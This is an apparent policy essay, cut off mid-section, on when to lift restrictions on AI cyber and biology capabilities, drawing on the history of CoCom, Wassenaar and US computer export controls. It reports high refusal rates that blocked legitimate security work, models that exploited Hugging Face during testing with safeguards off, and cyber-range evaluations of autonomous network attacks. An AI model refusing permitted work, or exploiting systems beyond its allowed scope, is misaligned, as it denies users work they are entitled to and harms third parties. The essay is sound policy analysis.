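# When and how to lift restrictions on AI capabilities: lessons from dual-use export controls and criteria for release

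## What it means to restrict or release an AI capability

AI developers now hold back part of what their systems can do. They most closely guard hacking (finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them) and some kinds of laboratory biology. Both are dual-use, meaning they have civilian as well as military or harmful uses. The same request may come from a hospital's security team or from somebody who wants to extort the hospital. Developers therefore offer the full ability to customers they have vetted and a reduced version to everybody else. They present this as temporary. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began restricting its strongest models in April 2026, it said it hoped eventually to offer their capabilities to all users, provided it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. When and how such a restriction should end, and on what evidence, is far from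 settled.

### Weights, hosted access and open weights

A large AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

With hosted access, the file stays on the provider's servers. The user sends a request over the internet, and the servers compute an answer and send it back. Because all traffic passes through machines the provider controls, the provider can add safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are built into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. The provider can also monitor accounts and run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers.

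When a provider releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the model's weights, run them offline and train them further, and further training can remove the refusals. The provider's classifiers and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover the downloaded copies, and nobody can recall those copies.

Four levels of access run from internal use to published weights, and the provider gives up some control at each step.

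| Level of access | What the provider can see | What it can block | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only (staff and invited testers) | All use, if it logs its own staff | Any use | Everything, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Vetted users (people and organisations that pass checks) | Who the user is, and usually the requests and answers | Chosen topics, with fewer blocks than the public meets | One customer's access, or the whole programme |
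| Public hosted use with safeguards | Requests and answers, but often little about the person behind the account | Requests that its safeguards recognise, and accounts | The model, or one ability, for everybody |
| Published weights | Download counts at most | Nothing, apart from what a licence forbids on paper | Nothing |

Internal use of a capability also carries risks. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had switched off its production safeguards for testing when its models exploited Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company paused some training afterwards. Withdrawing a capability affects only future use. Anthropic could suspend its then newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when US export controls were applied to them in June 2026, but no provider can take back an exploit that a customer has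 already saved, or answers that a rival has collected in bulk to train a competing model (known as distillation).

The contract also affects what the provider can see. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest restricted model, the company by default keeps all traffic on such models for 30 days for safety monitoring. But eligible security customers who already had a zero-retention agreement may keep it until a system is available to run automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. The provider may therefore have the fewest records of some of the users it restricts least.

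Access can also fall between vetted and public use. Anthropic, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), described products that run the restricted model in the background and give the user only a particular result, such as a list of suggested patches. The user never writes to the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This seems a sensible way to extend the benefit to more people without giving them direct access to the model. But a detailed report of a flaw is also of some use to an attacker, so Anthropic limits its own scanning product to code the customer owns.

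### Releasing a model and releasing a capability

A single model can be public in some respects and closed in others, so the usual news description of a company "releasing a model" is too imprecise for restricted capabilities.

A developer can release a capability to some types of users and withhold it from others without changing the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, have the same weights. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. If a request triggers a classifier, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it and the user is notified. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers without the cyber classifiers. For biologists, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry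 classifiers but keep the cyber ones.

The arrangement still applies to the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. Access to Mythos has widened in stages. It began with a small group under Project Glasswing, which later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. By late November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for access through two standing verification programmes.

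OpenAI does it differently. Its programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards from a general model, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. The difference between the tiers is larger than one might expect. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company measured how often its models would respond to requests for advanced offensive techniques, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login:

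- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with all safeguards: 1.5 percent
- the same model through Daybreak Blue: 2.0 percent
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained model, through Daybreak Red: 95.0 percent

Removing the outer layer had almost no effect on these requests, presumably because the refusals were in the weights. Only further training removed them. The figures come from OpenAI's own test, which measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer works, and Blue users do gain on more ordinary tasks such as investigating a break-in. Still, "reduced safeguards" can evidently mean very different things, so knowing what a vetted user can do requires knowing which layer the provider has removed.

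To enter Daybreak, users must verify their identity, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring and limits on use. Since September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key. The newest special model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a select group of approved Red customers could use it at launch, with all Red customers to follow in the coming weeks. OpenAI split the release of GPT-6 Astra, the general model of the same generation, planning a broad version while keeping the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. In November it opened early testing of Astra for defensive work to more organisations through Blue. Google has a comparable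 scheme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

A decision to lift a restriction therefore has to specify a capability, a group of users and a level of access, because naming a model does not identify any of these.

### Why developers restrict hacking ability now

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds simulated computer networks for practising attacks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In the institute's tests, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

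The institute then built harder ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path that the designers had put there for models to find. Zero Energy had no such path, and the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026), in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, set out to test whether a model could discover one for itself. On 1 December the AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

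| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The times and costs are therefore probably lower than they would be against a real company of similar quality. The institute also had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't measure what a member of the public can do with the hosted product. But it comes close to showing what someone could do if they got the model without its blocks, whether through a vetted account, a successful trick or a stolen copy of the weights, and any decision to restrict the model has to address that risk.

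The result also fits OpenAI's classification. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can, without human intervention, find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI first gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra has it too.

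Restriction gives defenders time to prepare for such abilities. Anthropic's stated purpose for Glasswing was to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a capability before the public does. It closes even if no one decides to end it, because other developers catch up. In 2025 the AI Security Institute measured open-weight models as 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and it has since found that the gap is smaller.

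### Early error and late error

A restriction on a dual-use capability prevents some harm but also causes some, including the loss of the good that people would have done with the capability. The harm it prevents tends to shrink over time, as rival products appear and defenders repair their systems, while the harm it causes may well grow. Lifting a restriction while it still prevents more harm than it causes is an early error, and keeping it once it no longer does is a late error.

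The harm from releasing a capability too early is easier to see than the harm from restricting it too long. Suppose a provider releases a hacking capability to the public and a criminal uses it against a water company. The attack has a victim and a date, and a log probably ties it to an account. Journalists can find out who approved the release. Now suppose the provider waits six months too long, and an attacker without access to the model finds a flaw at another water company that an engineer there would have used the model to find. Nobody, including the engineer, will ever connect that attack to the restriction.

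Some of the losses from waiting to lift restrictions can be counted, because they appear as refused or redirected requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. According to Fried, OpenAI conceded that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work and warned that the safeguards might stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model for the time being. No one can count what would have followed if these requests had been answered, though the effects could be considerable. Shao reports that OpenAI's researchers, using GPT-6 Cyber, built working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, the core software of many servers. We can only guess how many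 of those flaws a wider group of defenders would have found and patched with earlier access, and how many would have been found first by attackers.

Restrictions also harm people who are not users. Axios observed in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools, in an industry where access to models has become a competitive advantage. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed the drawbacks of restricting weights in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a policy analysis whose references run to May 2024. Outsiders are less able to examine a closed model, which slows research, including safety research, and talent and investment may move to more permissive countries. If those countries publish comparable weights, the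 risk persists regardless of US policy.

This asymmetry would probably push a cautious official towards lifting restrictions too late, because officials are blamed for visible harm. Its effect on companies is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access, and OpenAI regards security customers as an important route to more business sales, so delay costs both companies revenue they can easily measure. A company's judgement can also change quickly. When Anthropic announced the extension of Glasswing, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. In June 2026 it launched Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough. Anthropic may have been right both times, but it was assessing its own product.

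If a model's weights are published, a criminal can run it on his own machines without leaving a log with the provider, and investigators may never learn which model he used. A mistaken early release of weights can therefore be nearly as hard to detect as a mistaken delay, and nobody can undo it.

### Export controls as a comparison

Governments have faced this kind of decision before. Export controls are laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go abroad, and many of the controlled items are dual-use. For computers and encryption, among others, officials have had to judge whether a control still kept anything from an adversary and what it cost their own industry. They have also had to decide on decontrol, the removal or loosening of a restriction, usually with poor information and under pressure from both exporters and the military. The AI cases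 are at most a few months old, but the export cases are decades old, so researchers can look up what happened after a government acted or failed to act.

Model weights differ from physical goods mainly in that they can be copied at almost no cost. If a government wrongly licenses the export of ten machines, a buyer who wants an eleventh must come back for another license or learn to build one. A developer that wrongly publishes a set of weights can't limit the error by refusing later requests, because anyone who wants the weights can keep them permanently and pass them on. Recipients still need hardware to run the model, which limits how much each of them can do with it. Published weights are therefore more like encryption software or a technical document than a computer or a satellite. Hosted access is closer to a service that the supplier can cut off, so the harm from a mistake is limited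 to what users do before the supplier notices.

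## How export control regimes decide to remove an item

During the Cold War, a US company that wanted to sell a controlled machine tool to the Soviet bloc needed approval from both the US government and its allies. The US government and the allied committee in Paris each had a procedure for removing items from control, and successors of both procedures are still in use.

### CoCom and the core list

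The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) aligned Western controls on exports to communist countries from 1949 until 1994. It was an informal body without a treaty, and its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and later Australia. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987), CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods, and added an item only if every member agreed. One reason to list a dual-use item was that the communist countries lacked it and were unlikely to close the gap within a reasonable period. That reason should no longer apply once they catch up, but a member has to notice the change and persuade the others.

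CoCom usually considered removals during its list reviews. Until 1985 it reviewed its lists every three years. It then began to review a quarter of the list each year and to publish the changes annually, though a member could still propose essential changes to the other three quarters. Removing an item needed the committee's approval, just as adding one did. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan argued for years for much deeper cuts, because they thought a list without widely available goods would be more credible and easier to enforce. The United States resisted most. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, concluded that it accepted only incremental change, and only under severe pressure from its allies.

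CoCom members could also loosen a control without deleting the item. Under the strictest grade, the general embargo, a government needed unanimous approval for each sale. Under a middle grade, it only had to notify the committee 30 days before shipment. Under the loosest grade, it decided alone and sent the committee monthly statistics. Moving a product to the loosest grade gave its exporter most of the benefit of deletion, while the committee still had a record of members' sales.

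In June 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, the members agreed to replace the dual-use list with a much shorter "core list". *Deregulating Dual-Use Exports to Russia* (Tarlowe, 1994) dates the resulting revision to 1991. In an ordinary review, a member that wants an item removed must persuade all the others, but if the members draw up a new list and listing needs unanimity, that burden falls on any member that wants the item included. It is hard to say how much this change in procedure contributed to the cut, because the threat had also shrunk so much.

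### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom disbanded in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The Arrangement has 42 member states, according to the World Trade Organization. One of them is Russia, the main successor to the Soviet Union, the state CoCom was set up to keep technology from.

A member government proposes a change to the list, national experts argue over its wording during the year, and the members' annual plenary adopts it. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so any one government can block an addition or a deletion. Its current *Control Lists* include the changes agreed in December 2025. Each government then has to put them into its own law, and they take effect on different dates in different countries.

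Wassenaar members need consensus to change the control list, but not to approve individual sales. *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson 2005) notes that members cannot block one another's transactions, as CoCom's members could for the most sensitive goods. Removing an item from the list therefore ends a shared commitment to control it, but even while the item is listed, one member can sell it to a buyer that another has refused.

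The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) contains the criteria for choosing dual-use items. An item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. The experts should then consider four further matters:

- whether buyers can get it outside the member states
- whether governments can control its export effectively
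- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it
- whether another regime already controls it, which is normally a reason to leave it off

Two of these criteria concern licensing and customs work, so a dangerous item may still be a poor candidate for the list if officials cannot recognise or stop it. The criteria also leave members much discretion, because they set no score below which members must remove an item and no date for applying the test again. None of them concerns what civilian users lose.

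### The American foreign availability test

US law goes further by obliging the government to act when it finds that an item is available abroad. In 1969, Congress began requiring the executive branch to justify controls on products that adversaries could buy elsewhere. The Export Administration Act of 1979 and its 1985 amendments established a procedure for assessing foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export licensing, sets out the detailed rules in Part 768 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*.

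Anyone may claim at any time that a controlled item is available from foreign sources. If BIS denies a company's licence application, the company can make the same claim for that sale within 90 days of the denial. A government technical advisory committee can also certify that an item is available, and the Secretary of Commerce can start an assessment unprompted. A company that successfully challenges a denial gets permission only for the items, countries and quantities in its application, so that a series of small sales does not undo the control.

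BIS first checks that the claim has enough evidence behind it. It then announces an assessment and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for what they know. Catalogues, sales receipts, photographs, trade-fair exhibits and eyewitness reports can all count as evidence. The item must pass four tests:

- **Available in fact.** The target country makes the item or can obtain it from a third country.
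- **Foreign source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** For a controlled country, the supply meets its military needs, so that US exports would not add significantly to its military potential.
- **Comparable quality.** The foreign item resembles the American one in function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life, and in anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

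BIS makes a recommendation and the Secretary of Commerce decides. Defense and State advise but have no veto. The Secretary has four months to decide a company's claim and 90 days to decide a committee's, but no deadline for an assessment the Secretary began. If the finding is positive, the Secretary removes the national security control on the item and on less sophisticated versions of it. A claimant can appeal a negative finding.

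The president can keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability by determining that lifting it would harm national security. The government must then negotiate with the countries that supply the item to try to end that supply. The override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to twelve more after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the foreign supply continues after the talks, BIS must remove the licence requirement.

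The procedure covers only national security controls and exempts encryption products that the government moved from the munitions list in 1996. Parts of it are out of date. The text in force in June 2026 still gives the "former COCOM regime" up to four months to review a proposal. It also lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania as controlled countries, although all five now belong to NATO and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

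### How often the test led to decontrol

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the procedure in its early years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) covers the 35 assessments that Commerce had begun by July 1987. Commerce had completed nine of them:

| Result | Cases | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Decontrol | 2 | Automatic wafer saws, a type of infrared detector |
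| No licence needed under the existing rules | 3 | Floppy disks, two kinds of spectrometer |
| No foreign availability, control kept | 4 | Aerial film, Winchester disk drives, mask alignment systems, digital office switching systems |

Commerce had a 90-day standard, but the nine completed cases took 16 months on average, with a median of 12, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months. Gathering evidence and drafting took longest, with a median of seven months. Foreign manufacturers' product details were hard to obtain, and the office had only 19 staff.

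Disagreement with the Defense Department accounted for much of the rest. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that an item was available abroad but had never disputed a finding that an item was unavailable. In ten unfinished cases, Commerce had drafted a positive finding and Defense had replied. One of these cases had waited more than three years since the reply, and two others more than two years. GAO concluded that Commerce was reluctant to overrule Defense, although Commerce believed it had the authority to do so. Commerce denied being reluctant and said that national security required it to consider Defense's arguments fully.

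Defense asked for a presidential override in four cases. The president declined in three, those for jig grinders (precise metal-finishing machines), wire bonders (used to assemble chips) and 16-bit microcomputers. The White House told Commerce on 29 June 1987 to start decontrolling the three items. Defense then produced new evidence against the finding on wire bonders, and it took Commerce until 23 December to free certain models for sale to Western countries.

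The wafer saws, which cut silicon for chips, were the first success. Commerce published its finding in July 1986 and lifted the licence requirement for Western countries within a week. Sales to the Soviet bloc had to wait for CoCom, and the notice permitting them came eight months later. It took two of those months to clear the cables instructing the American delegation in Paris to raise the subject.

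Given this record, companies made little use of the procedure. GAO told Congress in March 1987 that it had received very few requests, and company officials said that industry would not participate actively until it saw positive findings and decontrol, though new claims began to arrive that spring. The procedure remained in use after the Cold War. BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) opened a case on whether China could obtain plasma etching equipment, which chipmakers use, without American suppliers.

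### Forms of decontrol

Governments can loosen a control in at least five ways, which differ in how much they can still see and take back.

| Form | What changes | What the government keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion from the list | Exporters no longer need a licence under that entry | Little beyond ordinary trade records | Wafer saws, 1987 |
| Raised threshold | Less capable versions leave control | Control of the more capable versions | Controllable-pitch propellers below a set capacity, 1987 |
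| Licence exception with reporting | Exporters need no approval for each sale | Records of sales, and the power to withdraw the exception | CoCom's loosest grade |
| Change by destination | Some countries get easier terms | Control of sales to the others | CoCom's easier terms for China in 27 categories, agreed in 1985 |
| Sunset date | The control ends unless somebody renews it | The option to renew | The presidential override, after 6 to 18 months |

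The licence exception most closely resembles hosted access to an AI model. Under guidelines that Wassenaar's members adopted in 2006, an exporter using an exception should record what it shipped, when, how much and to whom. The government may require registration and reports, and may revoke the exporter's right to use the exception. It can find out where goods went and stop further shipments, but it cannot recover goods already shipped.

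Changing controls by destination depends on buyers not passing the item on. The United States therefore required foreign holders of many American goods to get its permission before re-exporting them. Its main allies resented this requirement and did not copy it.

Sunset dates on the whole export control system have a poor record of ending controls. The export controls of 1940 were due to expire after two years, but Congress kept extending them. Congress set the Export Control Act of 1949 to expire in 1951, then renewed it seven times by 1965. When the 1979 act later lapsed, presidents kept the licensing system running under emergency powers. Renewal became routine because hardly anybody was willing to end every control at once. A sunset on a single item is more likely to end the control, especially if the law caps the number of renewals, as it does for the override.

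### What foreign availability proves

A finding of foreign availability means that a control no longer works, even though the item may still be dangerous. A jig grinder was as useful to a Soviet arms factory after the Commerce Department's finding as before it. The argument for decontrol was that the factory could get a comparable machine anyway, so the restriction reduced American firms' sales without hindering the Soviet army.

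That argument holds only for the adversary in question. The quantity test refers to the military needs of a state, which can use trading companies and intelligence services to find a supplier. A small group may not be able to buy what a state can. Even when a rival government has a substitute for an AI capability, a restriction may still stop the opportunistic misuser, a person with few resources who can do harm only if access is easy.

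The test also applies late, because the foreign product must already exist in adequate quality and quantity, and by then its makers may have taken the customers. Wallerstein and Snyder cite an estimate that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. A claimant may submit evidence of such costs, but none of the four tests depends on them, so the procedure has no way to remove a control that costs a great deal but still works slightly. It also doesn't cover cases where an adversary has stopped being hostile or defenders now have protection against a weapon. CoCom's members responded to their adversary's reduced hostility in 1990 by political agreement, without any finding about supply.

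### Why existing controls tend to stay

Under a unanimity rule, a single member can block both removals from the control list and additions to it. In a new field, the rule can therefore delay controls that most members want. CoCom's dual-use list was long by the 1980s, and there the rule preserved old entries.

Rivalry between agencies had the same effect. Defense stood to be blamed for a harmful sale, so it unsurprisingly challenged only the positive findings. GAO's evidence does not show that Defense was wrong, because the sample was small and GAO expressly did not judge whether Commerce's findings were valid. But the president refused to override three of them, which suggests that the White House thought Defense was asking for too much in those cases. Agencies can also change their minds. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) reports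 that by late 1993 Defense seemed to agree with Commerce that the thresholds for controlled computers were unrealistically low.

Scandals strengthened the tendency to keep controls in place. A widely noticed report by a National Academies panel described the controls' economic costs, and momentum for reform grew. Two months later, the press revealed that a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union an advanced machine tool. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the affair ended any serious consideration of looser controls under President Reagan. But the sale had broken existing rules, so it supported the case for better enforcement at least as much as the case for a longer control list.

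A control list may also become ineffective if nobody can remove items from it. Wallerstein and Snyder describe allies who could not convince Washington that certain low-end goods were no longer strategic and stopped enforcing the controls on them. American exporters still had to comply. This is probably the worst outcome for everyone except the adversary, because the goods get through and the allies get used to ignoring the list.

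### The case for slow removal

Defenders of slow removal can reply that some exports cannot be taken back. During the détente of the 1970s, Western companies built the Soviet Union a complete truck factory on the Kama River, and the Soviet army later used its trucks in the invasion of Afghanistan. CoCom responded by refusing all exceptions to its general embargo for sales to the Soviet Union, but this could not undo the transfer of the factory. A control can also be worth keeping even if it only delays an adversary. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, argued that controls could not completely block the spread of weapons of mass destruction but could make it slower and more expensive, which would give other measures time to work.

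Tarlowe applied similar reasoning to Russia after the Soviet collapse. Its government was unstable, it had some 27,000 nuclear warheads, and an ultranationalist might come to power. Modern telephone equipment would also make Russian communications harder for American intelligence to tap. Supporters of decontrol answered that Russia could buy the equipment elsewhere and that trade would help democracy there. If other countries would have sold Russia the equipment, keeping the American control would not have protected the wiretaps or anything else for long.

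The reply is persuasive when officials do not yet know whether the adversary has a substitute and when the release would be permanent. It justifies demanding strong evidence and starting with a threshold or a group of countries that officials can later change, but not leaving the decision open indefinitely. In 1987 both houses of Congress passed bills that would have removed the licence requirement for an exporter who alleged foreign availability if the Commerce Department did not publish a finding within 180 days (House) or 120 days (Senate). The Defense Department feared that strategic goods would be released without proper analysis. The Office of Technology Assessment, discussing the review of licence applications, thought that agencies could be thorough and still meet deadlines, provided that they had enough staff and that silence counted as a decision.

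Much of the delay GAO found came from disputes over access to evidence and had little to do with analysis. Commerce would not photocopy entire case files for Defense but invited Defense's staff to read them at Commerce. Defense said it lacked the people to do so, and it did not supply the documents behind its own objections either.

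## Computers: raising the threshold on a forecast of supply

The foreign availability test was too slow for the computer market. In May 1994 an executive of the workstation maker Sun Microsystems testified that his company's products had an average life of 18 months (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). For high-performance computers, which scientists and weapons designers use for their heaviest calculations, the US government relied instead on estimates of what would soon be on sale everywhere. Between 1996 and 2002 it raised almost a hundredfold the performance level at which a military buyer in China or Russia needed a licence.

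### The measure and the country tiers

The controls rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula CoCom adopted in 1990. The formula combines the speed of a machine's processing elements with the length of the numbers they handle and, to a lesser extent, the speed at which data move inside the machine. An official could work out the rating from a specification sheet without running a program. As Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart explain in *Building on the Basics* (1995), the formula's designers wanted something simple that did not depend on software and suited many kinds of machine. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, a common type in 1998, had a rating of about 408 MTOPS.

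In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world's countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Sales that needed a licence from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | None |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland and Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
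| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Practically all, with refusal the normal answer |

Most of the later argument concerned tier 3. In August 2000 the administration dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers there and set a single threshold of 28,000. The threshold rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and, under President Bush, to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO counted seven revisions of the computer controls since 1993, most of them in the last two years.

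### The floor and the ceiling

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues before the 1996 change, and officials used its findings to set the thresholds. It begins with three premises that must all hold for a control to make sense: some important military problems need powerful computers, some hostile countries are able to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that let governments control them.

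The study derives a floor and a ceiling for the threshold from these premises. The floor is the power of the best machine that a hostile country can get despite the controls, whether it builds the machine itself or obtains a Western one. The ceiling is the least power needed for any sensitive military use that requires more than the floor. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters by restricting machines that hostile countries can get anyway, while one above the ceiling lets those countries buy machines powerful enough for a sensitive use. Once the floor exceeds what every sensitive use needs, no threshold can work.

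Finding the floor means judging when a machine has become uncontrollable. The study's criteria include small size, a low entry price, sale through dealers, thousands of units in use and easy upgrading. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold its PowerChallenge in 1994 for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full eighteen. A buyer could order a small one below the threshold and add processors later without telling the manufacturer. The study assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped, when many were in use and a second-hand market had formed. That put the floor at roughly 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and 7,600 in 1997.

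For the ceiling, the researchers asked engineers for the smallest computer on which they could do their work. The engineers often named computers far less powerful than the ones they used. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, but its senior computing staff thought a 0.8-MTOPS machine would have been just enough. The table compares four uses with the two floors.

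| Military use | Least power needed (MTOPS) | Deniable in 1995, floor 4,200 | Deniable in 1997, floor 7,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-22 fighter | 958 at most | No | No |
| Designing a candidate for the next strike aircraft | About 3,500 | No | No |
| Developing acoustic sensors | From about 7,000 | Yes | Only the most demanding versions |
| Military weather forecasting | From about 10,000 | Yes | Yes |

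In 1995, then, a workable threshold had to lie between about 4,200 and 7,000. Any level in that range would have given up almost no military uses that were still controllable, and the upper end would have burdened exporters least. By 1997 the floor would have risen past some of the sensor uses, and weather forecasting and similar uses, which needed 10,000 or more, would then have set the ceiling. The study expected the floor to exceed 16,000 before 2000, which would have put most of the uses it had examined beyond control. It also expected new, more demanding uses to appear, so it did not predict an end date for the policy. It recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

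The same comparison is possible for an AI capability. The floor would be what an attacker can already do with models that anyone can download, and the ceiling would be the minimum ability that a serious attack requires.

GAO reviewed the study in 1998 and found the floor poorly supported. The study offered no data on how many machines had leaked to hostile countries or what it would cost to stop the leaks. It estimated that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. The departments had asked what China or Russia could do with the computers, but the study described what the American military did with them. The study's principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary information. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, well below the floor they accepted.

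Agencies also disagreed about whose machines made up the floor. GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, that only three Japanese firms competed with them worldwide, and that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department answered that foreign availability was a Cold War concept and that availability anywhere was what mattered in a global market. Commerce had a point, since a Chinese institute can use a leaked American machine just as well as a Japanese one. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency observed that the United States helped create this availability by exporting computers and parts, which would mean that each relaxation raises the floor and helps justify the next.

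### Sales to weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules let the exporter decide whether a tier 3 customer was civilian or military. In February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had bought American computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. He said they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia. Silicon Graphics had sold them without an export licence. Only months earlier, the US administration had rejected applications by Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell computers to the same ministry.

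Silicon Graphics' chief executive said Russian officials had described the machines' purpose as environmental science, and he admitted "serious judgmental errors". The laboratory had bought the machines under its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. According to Johnston, critics pointed out that a Commerce Department directory for exporters listed the institute as a designer of nuclear weapons, and that its work was clear from its website.

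GAO reports that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and that IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

The Chinese cases were less clear. In April 1997 the head of export administration at Commerce told Congress that 47 American supercomputers were in use in China. One buyer was the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Critics argued only that the academy could use its Silicon Graphics machine to design weapons, and China did not then let American officials inspect the computers.

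The Chelyabinsk sale was still illegal under the higher thresholds. Press reports put the machines at about 4,500 MTOPS, and a weapons laboratory needed a licence for anything above 2,000. But a civilian buyer could now get the same machine without a licence, so the control depended on a salesman's judgement of who the customer was. Under the previous rules, the government would have seen the order first.

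Congress dealt with this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, passed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify Commerce of any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to inspect every such computer after delivery. These inspections had limited value because an inspector could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating. In January 2002 Commerce still had more than 700 checks outstanding, and it said that the Chinese government dictated the schedule.

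The act also required the president to report to Congress before raising a threshold in the future. The report had to cover how far other countries could supply machines between the old and new levels, all the militarily significant uses of such machines, and the effect of those uses on national security.

### The 32-processor forecast

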